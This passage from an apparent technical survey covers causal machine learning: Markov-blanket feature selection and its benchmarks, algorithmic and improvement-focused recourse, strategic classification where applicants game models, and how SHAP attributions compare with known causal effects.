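So a descendant of the target becomes a cause of the prediction if it is an input that the model uses. An ideal model uses the target's children, except in coincidences such as the exact cancellation above. It uses more distant descendants only if they belong to the blanket for another reason, as when one child also affects another, or if the data do not fully record the variables that separate them from the target.

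If a target has no children among the features, its Markov blanket consists only of direct causes, as Yang, Ghassami and colleagues prove in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (2020). They apply this to 10,000 hard drives, using 90 days of readings to predict whether each drive fails at the end of the period. The failure comes after the readings, so it cannot cause them. Their method chose seven of the 36 features, and a model trained on those seven performed about as well as one trained on all 36.

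The seven features do not necessarily cause failures. One of them counts the sectors a drive can no longer read, and resetting the counter would not save the drive. The count is probably an effect of physical wear, which also leads to failure. The data contain no direct record of the wear, so it is a hidden common cause, and the theorem does not apply.

### What extra columns cost

If the full set of features is also sufficient, the only statistical reason to prefer the blanket is that training data are limited. For ordinary least-squares regression, we can calculate the benefit of using only the blanket exactly.

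Suppose the true relationship is linear, the features are normally distributed, and the noise around the best prediction has variance σ². Let X be the table of training data, with n rows and p columns. Noise in the training data makes the estimated weights differ from the true ones, and the covariance of these errors is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a new case with features x, the errors in the weights therefore add an average of

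σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

to the squared error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over all possible training tables is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), and the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over new cases is p. This gives the formula that Wan and colleagues use:

extra squared error = σ²p / (n − p − 1)

The formula applies to any sufficient set of p columns. It does not matter how strongly a column is related to the target, because the model must estimate a weight for it in either case. Suppose there are 1,000 training rows and the blanket has 20 features:

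| Columns in the table | Extra squared error, all columns | Extra squared error, blanket only | Reduction in typical error from using the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04σ² | 0.02σ² | 1% |
| 200 | 0.25σ² | 0.02σ² | 10% |
| 400 | 0.67σ² | 0.02σ² | 22% |
| 800 | 4.02σ² | 0.02σ² | 55% |

"Typical error" here is the square root of the average squared error. This error rises steeply as the number of columns approaches the number of rows, and once columns outnumber rows, ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

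With many rows and few columns, it hardly matters whether a model uses only the Markov blanket or all the features. The simulations by Piccininni and colleagues had 24 features and 10,000 rows. Where they could compare all their models, the average calibration error was 0.0196 with the blanket and 0.0198 with all the features, and the model with all the features was better calibrated in 43% of the data sets.

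### The 3,450 tables

Other kinds of model have no such simple formula, so Wan and colleagues measured the effect of extra columns by simulation. Their benchmark, SCM3K, contains 3,450 synthetic tables, each with 1,000 rows and 40 to 1,000 features. They generated every table from a random causal graph, using six families of structural equations, some linear and some non-linear, including one in which the amount of noise varied from case to case. Because they knew each graph, they could read off the target's true blanket. They then trained six types of model twice on each table, once with all the features and once with only the blanket.

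| Model | How it works | Median reduction in error from using only the true blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Linear regression that shrinks all weights | 35% |
| MLP | A standard neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | A transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | A transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | A sum of many decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | Linear regression that sets many weights to zero | 2% |

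LASSO and XGBoost gain little because they already select features during training. Ridge gains the most because it gives nearly every column some weight. TabPFN and TabICL process a whole new table at once and make predictions without further training. Their developers rely on them to discount irrelevant columns, but the results show they do so only partly.

The benefit was small below 200 features and largest in wide tables where most columns lay outside the blanket, as the least-squares formula would suggest. The proportion of columns outside the blanket and the type of model each explained about 22% of the variation in the benefit. The family of equations explained about 1%, so it made little difference whether the relationships were linear.

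These simulations favour the Markov blanket because the tables contain every variable in the graph, no columns are duplicated, and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. All the targets are numerical, so the percentages may not carry over to classification. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly simulated and that the results still need validation on real data.

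### Blankets estimated from data

Outside a simulation, the developer does not know the true Markov blanket in advance. *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (Koller and Sahami, 1996) was the first paper to use Markov blankets to choose features. Koller and Sahami proposed removing a feature if it adds little or no information beyond the remaining features, and gave a fast algorithm that approximates this rule. Yu and colleagues note that the algorithm does not always find the true blanket.

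Grow-Shrink, from 1999, was the first published algorithm with such a guarantee, according to Aliferis and colleagues. It adds features that are informative about the target given those already chosen, then removes any that have become redundant. The guarantee assumes that its statistical tests are correct, and the number of rows needed for reliable tests grows exponentially with the size of the blanket. HITON, from 2003, reduces this problem by looking for the parents and children first, then the spouses.

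In principle, an algorithm could find the Markov blanket with one test per feature, checking whether the feature is still informative about the target given all the others. Yang and colleagues explain that this rarely works because, with many variables to control for, the data contain too few comparable cases. Practical algorithms instead run many tests that each control for only a few variables.

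Wan and colleagues estimated Markov blankets with Grow-Shrink, HITON and GES, which searches for the whole causal graph. They trained models on each blanket and counted how often these models had a lower error than the same type of model trained on all the features.

| Features | Method | Share of the blanket found | Share of chosen features in the blanket | Wins, Ridge | Wins, TabPFN | Wins, XGBoost | Runs completed |
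|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 33% | 83% | 7% | 1% | 14% | 99% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 49% | 21% | 49% | 99% |
| 40 | HITON | 43% | 76% | 11% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| 80 | GES | 14% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 80 | Grow-Shrink | 59% | 82% | 59% | 22% | 52% | 100% |
| 80 | HITON | 29% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 29% | 98% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 99% | 37% | 78% | 100% |
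| 200 | HITON | 49% | 82% | 58% | 1% | 56% | 99% |

In most of these comparisons, using all the features worked better. GES completed no runs at 100 features, and the other two methods reached only about 200 features within the computing budget, so none of them ran on the wide tables where the true blanket helps most. The tables with 200 or more features also came from sparser graphs, so width alone does not explain the improvement at 200 features.

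### Missing features, extra features and spouses

At 200 features, 82% of the features HITON selected belonged to the blanket, compared with 57% for Grow-Shrink. But Grow-Shrink found more of the blanket and won far more often. Leaving out a member of the blanket usually does more damage than including a useless column, because more data reduces the harm from a useless column but doesn't restore the missing information.

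In the four-variable system, omitting the allergy raises the error variance from 0.5 to 0.67, however many patients are in the training data. With 1,000 patients, a regression that keeps the allergy could include about 250 useless columns before its error variance reached 0.67.

When Wan and colleagues removed features from the true blanket or added others to it, a missing feature reduced performance more than an extra one in every comparison they report. They estimate that a selection must include roughly 80% of the blanket for TabPFN to do better with it than with all the features. None of the three algorithms reached that level on average at any width. TabPFN also did better with larger sets that contained the whole blanket than with all the features, but it did best with the exact blanket at every width.

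Spouses are the easiest members of the blanket to miss because they may carry no information about the target on their own. Wan and colleagues compared the true blanket with a set of only the target's parents and children. Including the spouses improved accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points for Ridge, and by 11 to 21 points for TabPFN in tables with 200 to 800 features.

Aliferis and colleagues found a much smaller loss in earlier simulations, reported in the second part of their 2010 work. They used nine networks and training samples of 200, 500 and 5,000 cases, and mainly measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Leaving out the spouses lowered AUC by at most 0.02. Estimated blankets also did better than in the newer study, coming within about 0.01 of the true ones with 500 cases. Selecting features gave better results than using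 all of them at every sample size.

The shape of the graphs probably explains much of the disagreement about spouses. In a random graph with 1,000 features and a 2% chance of an arrow between any two, a variable in the middle of the causal order has about 10 parents and 10 children, but more than 100 spouses. Aliferis and colleagues used networks modelled on real systems, in which one target had 26 parents and children and 18 spouses, and another had six parents and children and no spouses. A developer whose data resemble these networks would lose much less by overlooking the spouses.

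## Changing a feature to obtain a wanted prediction

Blöbaum and Shimizu's combined graph of the world and the model can be used to calculate how much someone must change a feature in the world for the model to return a wanted value. A rejected loan applicant wants to know this, but the change that gets the loan approved may not affect the target.

### Solving for the intervention

The obvious approach is to solve the model's equation for one input. Suppose a linear model has the constant w₀ and a weight wⱼ on each input Xⱼ. With the other inputs at their present values, the value of Xᵢ that gives the prediction d is

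Xᵢ = (d − w₀ − Σ wⱼXⱼ) / wᵢ, where the sum runs over the other inputs

In the four-variable lung system, the best prediction of disease severity was Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T, where C is smoke exposure, S is the cough and T is the allergy. A patient with C = 2, S = 4 and T = 0 has a predicted severity of 3. If the cough had still been 4, a prediction of 1 would have required C = −2, which is four units less exposure. But with that much less exposure, the patient would have had a milder disease and a milder cough, and the prediction would have fallen past 1 to −1.

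Blöbaum and Shimizu's method takes the milder cough into account. It has three steps:

1. Train the model and add Ŷ to the causal graph.
2. Find the feature with the largest total effect on Ŷ, counting every route through the graph.
3. Set that feature to an unknown value c, work out how c changes everything downstream, and solve for the c that makes the average prediction equal d.

In the third step, the algorithm goes through the graph from causes to effects and writes each variable as a constant plus a multiple of c. We also need our patient's noise terms. U_Y and U_S sum to S − T − C = 2, and since they have the same variance, our best estimate is 1 for each.

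| Variable | Expected value after do(C = c) |
|---|---|
| C | c |
| T | 0 |
| Y = C + U_Y | c + 1 |
| S = Y + T + U_S | c + 2 |
| Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T | c + 1 |

Setting c + 1 equal to 1 gives c = 0, so two units less exposure would have been enough. Replacing the patient's values with population averages gives the intervention for a whole population.

The simple formula can go badly wrong, as it does for the allergy. To lower the prediction to 1 by changing T alone, the formula requires T = 4, a much worse allergy. Blöbaum and Shimizu's method accounts for the cough changing with the allergy. The multiples of c then cancel, so no value of T gives the wanted prediction.

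If the relationships are nonlinear, there is usually no such formula, and one must search for the c that minimises (E[Ŷ | do(Xᵢ = c)] − d)². Blöbaum and Shimizu implemented only the linear case, for linear and logistic regression. They assume that the causal graph is known, and they do not restrict c to possible values.

### Random graphs and cars

They tested the method on 1,000 random linear systems, each with 20 root variables and 50 others. In each, they picked a target at random, labelled cases above its median as class 1, and trained a logistic regression on 1,000 cases. They then intervened on the feature with the largest total effect on the prediction, generated 1,000 new cases and counted how many the model assigned to class 1. In logistic regression, d is the log-odds of class 1, so choosing a higher d means aiming for a more confident classification.

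With the method's value of c, the share in class 1 rose with d and could be made as high as desired. With the simple formula, the share stayed at about 68% even for high values of d. Both versions changed the same feature, so the difference came only from the size and direction of the change.

The plateau probably occurs because the formula divides by the feature's weight, while the prediction changes according to the feature's total effect. If the two have opposite signs, the formula moves the prediction the wrong way, and a higher d moves it further. We would see a plateau at 68% if the signs agreed in about two thirds of the systems.

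Their other demonstration used data on 392 cars, with fuel economy in miles per gallon as the target. They estimated the causal graph with LiNGAM, an algorithm for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise. The number of cylinders had the largest effect on the prediction. For a wanted prediction of 15 miles per gallon, the method gave eight cylinders, for 21 it gave six, and for 30 it gave four. The simple formula gave negative or very large numbers of cylinders. Nobody tested these answers by modifying real cars, so the demonstration shows only that the method's answers are plausible.

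### What happens to the target

In the random systems, an intervention succeeded if the model assigned the case to class 1, whether or not the target had changed. Blöbaum and Shimizu acknowledge that their intervention is optimal for Ŷ but not for Y. They recommend using only the parents of Y as inputs if the aim is to change Y.

That is not always necessary. For our patient, do(C = 0) brings both the expected severity and the prediction to 1, although the inputs include a symptom and an allergy. This follows from the rule in the four-variable section, which requires the whole Markov blanket as input and no hidden common causes. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, prove a version of this for groups of similar people. If an action changes only causes of the target, the group's average prediction after the action equals the share of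 the group with a good outcome. So a developer can keep the accuracy that the target's effects provide, as long as people act only on the target's causes.

However, the method can also choose a feature that does not cause the disease. Suppose exposure had a weaker effect on the disease, so that Y = 0.3C + U_Y. The best prediction would then be 0.15C + 0.5S − 0.5T. A one-unit intervention would change the prediction by 0.3 for exposure and 0.5 for the cough, so the method would choose the cough. Intervening on the cough would not change the disease.

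### Advice that suppresses a symptom

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what people could change to get a better decision from a model that has decided against them. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest or easiest input change that flips the decision. Causal recourse instead looks for the easiest intervention after allowing for its effects on other features. It closely resembles Blöbaum and Shimizu's method, but also takes the difficulty of the intervention into account. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that these downstream effects can move a person much further past the decision boundary than a calculation that ignores them suggests, so a smaller change may be enough.

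Both kinds of advice aim at Ŷ. König and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. In their simulated population:

- half of the people are vaccinated;
- 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of Covid;
- 95% of people without Covid and 5% of people with it have no symptoms.

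A logistic regression trained on 2,000 cases gives a weight of 3.7 to being vaccinated and 5.1 to having no symptoms, with a constant of −4.3. The score is positive exactly when a person has no symptoms, so the decision depends on symptoms alone. The effort is set at 0.5 for getting vaccinated and 0.1 for removing symptoms. Both kinds of recourse therefore recommend removing the symptoms, for example with cough drops.

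When the rejected visitors follow this advice, they all get in, but it doesn't cure any of them. About 95% of them have Covid, so the model's accuracy for this group falls from about 95% to about 5%.

If the hospital then retrains the model on equal numbers of cases from before and after the advice, the weight on symptoms falls to 3.3 and the model rejects every unvaccinated person. Cough drops now reverse a rejection only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those originally rejected.

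### Aiming at the target

One remedy is to remove symptoms from the model, but that makes it less accurate. König and colleagues leave the model alone and change the advice. Their improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), what we know about the person) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome and γ is a confidence level that the user chooses. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the method never recommends suppressing a symptom.

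The method can use what we know about the person in two ways. With only the causal graph, it averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. The Covid example has no such features, so the estimate for vaccination is the population figure of 91%. With the full structural equations, the method can also use the person's symptoms to infer the unmeasured influences on them. For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, this gives a 99.5% chance that they would have been free of Covid if vaccinated.

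An applicant also wants to know whether the model will recognise the improvement. Suppose the model accepts people with a predicted probability above t, and let η be the share it accepts after the action. The predictions are at most 1 for those accepted and at most t for the rest, so their average is at most η + (1 − η)t. For an action on causes, the average prediction is also the probability of improvement, which is at least γ. Rearranging gives

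η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% will be accepted. This guarantee holds for the version that uses only the graph. For the individualised version, the decision-maker needs a second model that also uses the person's earlier record and the action they took.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated data sets, using the correct causal model of each. They also checked how often other models, trained on the same data and about equally accurate, would accept the people who had followed the advice. These are the results for the individualised methods at a confidence level of 95%:

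| Data | Recourse | Good outcome | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, all features causes | Causal | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Three variables, one feature an effect | Causal | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programming skill | Causal | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
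| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid screening | Causal | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

In the programming data, causal recourse recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, such as adding contributions. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or more experience, which would take about a hundred times as much effort. In the first row, every feature is a cause of the outcome, so gaming is impossible, but causal recourse moves people only just past the threshold of 0.5, where about half of them have a good outcome.

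König and colleagues conclude that advice targeting only the prediction is unlikely to keep working once the model is refitted. Their Covid data are an exception, since the advice still worked in 99% of cases. But these refits used no data from people who had acted on the advice, and in the small Covid example the cough drops stopped working because the model was refitted on such data.

### Gaming and improvement

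Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects change their features in response to the model. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement a model encourages as the average of Y after people respond minus the average before. If this difference is positive, the model encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

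The same behaviour can be improvement or gaming. Suppose an employer's model gives higher scores to applicants who contribute to open-source software, and applicants respond by contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if better engineers merely tend to contribute more. The employer's records could look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues show that a model can use effects of the target without encouraging gaming. In their example, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the model uses only Z. People can change X and Z directly, and each person chooses the change that gives the best score after accounting for the effort it takes. If changing both together takes less effort than changing Z alone, they will raise X as well, and Y will improve. So we need to know how much effort each action takes, in addition to its effects.

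Their main theorem shows that we could find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph if we had a procedure that takes any prediction problem and either returns a model that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. For each arrow between two variables, V and W, we make W the target, let people change V without effort, and make every other change too difficult to be worthwhile. If V causes W, some model encourages improvement, so the procedure must return one. If W causes V, changing V cannot affect W, so the procedure must report that none exists.

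Observational data alone generally cannot reveal all these directions, so the designer also needs experiments or prior causal knowledge to design good incentives. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect, which excludes causes that change only how much the effect varies.

A designer who knows the causes can sometimes rely on them without losing accuracy. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) considers a target with measured causes and a hidden cause that also influences some other features. Suppose a borrower repays if their income plus family support is at least 10, and support, which the bank cannot see, ranges from 0 to 2. Income alone does not determine who will repay among borrowers with incomes between 8 and 10. But if the bank requires an income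 of 10, and every applicant is willing and able to raise their income by up to 2, everyone in this range will reach 10 and then repay. Those who still fall short had incomes below 8 and would not have repaid. The bank therefore makes no errors using income alone.

This requires that the hidden cause matter only within a limited range and that people can move out of that range. If the outcome is partly random everywhere, a model that uses only causes makes errors, but Góis and colleagues prove an upper limit on its expected cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They find no such limit for models that use all the features, because people can change the non-causal ones arbitrarily.

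### Retraining on people who took the advice

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask when a model retrained on data from such people will still accept them. They find that, if there are no hidden common causes, the retrained model can reject them only if the advice changes an effect of the target or the choice of who gets which advice depends on such an effect.

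They illustrate the first with patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. Y is how safe this would be on a given day, X is a long-term assessment, and E is the score in a short examination that day:

Y = X + U_Y
E = Y + U_E

All the independent terms have the same variance, so the best model gives X and E equal weight and accepts patients if X + E is at least zero. Suppose every rejected patient learns to answer the examination just well enough to reach this boundary. Their new score is −X, so it adds no information about their safety beyond X. The retrained model relies more on X and again rejects patients who took the advice and have a negative long-term assessment.

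The second problem can arise even when people act only on causes. In an example about hiring, half of the applicants have a degree, and a hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree only the qualified are.

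The original model accepts graduates because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, about 18% of them become qualified. Their records look the same as those of the original graduates, so they lower the share of graduates who are qualified. When people who took the advice make up 20% of the training data, only about 43% of the graduates in it are qualified, so the retrained model rejects every graduate.

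The rule that interventions on causes leave P(Y | blanket) correct assumes that the intervention is unrelated to the target's other causes. That assumption fails here, since the people who get degrees do so because of their GitHub records, which reflect their autonomy.

The lung system does not have this problem. When exposure changes, S − T − C stays the same, so the new record is as informative about the patient's noise terms as the old one. König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice about causes remains valid in a class of systems with this property, including linear systems with additive noise. Such advice also remains valid if the unmeasured influences are redrawn before the next decision, as the weather might be in the psychiatric example.

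The researchers tested the methods on five kinds of simulated system and on a linear model fitted to real college-admission data, where the target is a student's first-year grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate in the college setting fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not fall in any setting. The researchers deliberately made the target's effects easier to change than its causes, so we can't infer from the size of the drop what to expect elsewhere.

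Retraining may also happen many times. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model the repeated cycle of advice and retraining. For a linear model with weights w, the recommended action is

a = (κ/2) K⁻¹ G w

where K describes the costs of changing each feature, G contains the features' total effects on one another, and κ is the strength of people's response. The action changes the features and possibly the target, the developer retrains, and the new weights lead to new advice. The cycle is stable if retraining returns the same weights.

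On partly simulated loan data, complete retraining in every round settled quickly when κ was small but did not settle at κ = 5, 10 or 15. Smaller updates to the weights were more stable. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, complete retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers only values of κ below about 10⁻⁸, so it does not apply at the strengths used in these experiments.

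The recommended action in this model does not depend on a person's record, so everyone makes the same change. The model therefore omits the selection that caused the problem in the hiring example. The predictor also lacks a constant term, which could have absorbed a shift common to everyone. For these reasons, the results are better evidence that the cycle can be unstable than of when it will be.

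### When places are limited

Advice can fail even if the model never changes. If a university fills a fixed number of places with the highest-scoring applicants, the threshold rises when many rejected applicants raise their scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives an example in which applicants follow the advice, reach scores of about 0.51 and are rejected again. It proposes a method that predicts such shifts so that the advice stays valid for a chosen period.

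In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) tested several kinds of advice on four real data sets and two synthetic ones. Telling every rejected applicant who could reach the old threshold to do so required effort from them but barely raised their chance of acceptance compared with doing nothing. Setting a higher target for everyone worked better. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but required more effort, and most were close to the limit of what applicants could manage.

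Jabbari assumes that changes in the features are real changes in qualification, so gaming does not cause this failure. If 40% of applicants get places, at most two thirds of the other 60% could get in, and each would displace someone else. Advice that could work for a single applicant may therefore be useless when everyone receives it.

### When only the decision matters

Someone who wants a loan, a job or a hospital visit may reasonably object that they asked how to get it, not how to become a better candidate for it. In the programming data, the advice that improved people's skills took about a hundred times as much effort to follow as the advice that only got them accepted. The model can also be wrong about a person. About 5% of the visitors rejected in the Covid example are not infected, and for them, taking cough drops corrects the model's mistake.

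König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. Miller and colleagues cite an argument by Burrell and colleagues that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over decisions about them.

The case for improvement-focused advice is strongest when the institution gives it. If the institution promises to accept people who have only suppressed a symptom, it commits itself to wrong decisions, and in the hospital example other patients would bear the risk. If it makes no promise, people may spend money and effort changing something that the next model doesn't use. Neither is a reason to think an individual is wrong to want a quick change in a decision that will be made only once.

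Applicants' welfare also depends on what happens after they are accepted. Góis and colleagues compare a bank that ignores how applicants will respond with one that anticipates their response. Under their assumptions, the second bank accepts fewer people, so applicants who care only about getting the loan are worse off. But a borrower who games the model may later default and lose their home. If that loss is large enough, applicants as a group can be better off with the stricter bank, because more of them become able to repay.

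Some people want to contest a decision rather than change themselves. König and colleagues describe someone refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid, perhaps because vaccines differ between countries. Improvement-focused advice would be to get vaccinated and would not mention the country. To contest the decision, the person needs to know that the prediction would have been lower if the recorded country had been different, even though they cannot change their country of origin and it does not cause the infection.

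## Feature attributions compared with known causal effects

People often explain a model's prediction with an attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to it. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used methods for calculating these scores. A high SHAP value does not by itself show that the feature causes the target. We can compare SHAP values with causal effects in the four-variable lung system because we know the true effects there.

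### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. Each member's share is the increase in earnings when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

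Let v(B) be the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set B. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where B contains the features that come before i in the order. The scores always add up to the amount there is to share.

For a patient with heavy smoke exposure (C = 2), a very bad cough (S = 6) and a bad allergy (T = 2), the ideal model, Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T, predicts a severity of 3. The average prediction is 0, so the attributions divide 3 units among the three features.

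To calculate v(B), we need values for the features outside B. The simplest choice is to draw them from the whole population. Their average is then zero, so adding a feature changes v by its weight times its value, regardless of the order in which features are added. The scores are 1 for exposure, 3 for the cough and −1 for the allergy. But in reality, the patient's exposure adds 2 to the expected severity of the disease, and the cough and the allergy add nothing.

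### Filling in absent features

Drawing the absent features from the whole population gives the marginal version of SHAP. The conditional version draws them from cases that share the known values. If we know only that C = 2, the marginal version combines this exposure with the coughs of random people. The conditional version combines it with the coughs of people whose exposure is also 2, which are worse than average. For our patient, the two versions give these values of v:

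| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 3 |
| T | −1 | 0 |
| C and S | 4 | 3.33 |
| C and T | 0 | 2 |
| S and T | 2 | 2.67 |
| C, S and T | 3 | 3 |

Each conditional value is the best prediction of disease severity from its set of features, because it averages the ideal model's output over the features we don't know, given those we do. With these values, the cough contributes 3 when it comes first, 1.33 after exposure only, 2.67 after the allergy only, and 1 when it comes last, which averages to 2 over the six orders. Exposure gets 1.17 and the allergy gets −0.17, so the cough still scores highest.

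In general, the two versions agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods.

### The model's inputs and the features in the world

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal expectations as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with the marginal expectations.

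Their argument splits each feature into two nodes. One is the true feature, such as a patient's actual cough, and the other is the formal input, the number that the program receives. The true feature normally determines the input, and the inputs determine the prediction. To find out what one input contributes, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. This cuts the arrow from the true feature to that input. The inputs have no arrows between them, so the others keep their usual distribution:

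E[Ŷ | do(inputs in B = x_B)] = E[f(x_B, the other inputs)]

The right side is the marginal version of v(B). We can calculate it without knowing anything about cause and effect in the world, including whether the target causes some of the features.

The conditional version can credit a feature that the model does not use. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two yes-or-no features are always equal, and each is 1 in half of all cases. The model returns the value of the first feature and does not use the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The conditional version credits each feature with 0.25, because learning either one reveals the prediction. The marginal version credits the first feature with the whole 0.5.

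Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone movement data. They took the correct score to be the feature's weight times its distance from its average. The marginal version came much closer to this score than the conditional one. But that formula assumes we want to know about changes to the inputs, so the experiments cannot show that this is the right question.

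The marginal version suits an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know how much a feature reveals about the prediction, whether or not the model uses it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the contrast as "true to the model" versus "true to the data". Neither version estimates how changing the feature in the world would affect the target. The most common software uses the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

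*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the marginal version often feeds the model combinations of values that could never occur. This does no harm in a linear model, but a flexible model may return almost anything for such inputs. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the features include a person's credit and whether they failed a check that only people with bad credit can fail. The model has no output for someone with good credit and a failed check, so ordinary Shapley values are undefined.

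### Five small systems

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared SHAP values with true effects in systems whose equations they knew. To measure a feature's effect, they set it to one standard deviation above its mean, then to one below, and divided the difference in the average of Y by the standard deviation of Y. FADO is their own method for estimating this effect from a table of data.

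They began with five small causal systems and averaged the results over 50 random choices of the arrows' strengths:

| System | Feature | True effect on Y | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁, a direct cause | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁, which shares a cause with Y | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁, an upstream cause | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂, a direct cause | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
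| Y → X₁ | X₁, an effect | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| X₁ → K ← Y | K, a collider | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

We should compare SHAP values with one another, because they are on a different scale from the causal effects. A direct cause and an effect of the target both score 0.52, and the collider scores 0.53. The upstream cause, X₁, scores only 0.08, although changing it would change Y a great deal. X₁ is outside the Markov blanket, so it doesn't improve the prediction once the model has X₂. In an example from *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), one variable affects salary only through two others, and marginal SHAP gives it a score of exactly zero.

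SHAP does well on the feature that shares a cause with Y, because the model also has the common cause as an input.

FADO separated the causes from the other features in all five systems, but it underestimated the true effects by 30% to 50%.

### 500 unseen systems per setting

FADO is a neural network that takes a whole table of data, with one column marked as the target, and returns an estimated effect for every feature. Flaxman and colleagues trained it for 150,000 steps, each using eight synthetic tables. They generated the tables from 11 families of random causal systems, including linear and non-linear ones and some with hidden common causes. They knew the equations behind each table, so they could work out the true effects and train the network to reproduce them.

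They then tested several methods on 500 new systems per setting. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects. "Simple correlation" means scoring each feature by its correlation with Y. LiNGAM is the algorithm that Blöbaum and Shimizu used on their car data.

| Setting | Features | SHAP | Simple correlation | LiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
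| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 8 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 13 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Polynomial | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Random neural networks | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Hidden common cause | 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mixed variable types | 5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

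SHAP was never a better guide to the true effects than simple correlation. One likely reason is that an upstream cause stays correlated with the target even when a later variable makes it useless to the model. SHAP also became less reliable as the number of features grew.

FADO did best except where LiNGAM's assumptions held. This was a favourable test for FADO, because the new systems came from the same families as its training data. The tables were also small. On tables with 64 features and densely connected graphs, even a version trained on tables of that width reached a correlation of only 0.36.

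### An e-mail trial with a leak

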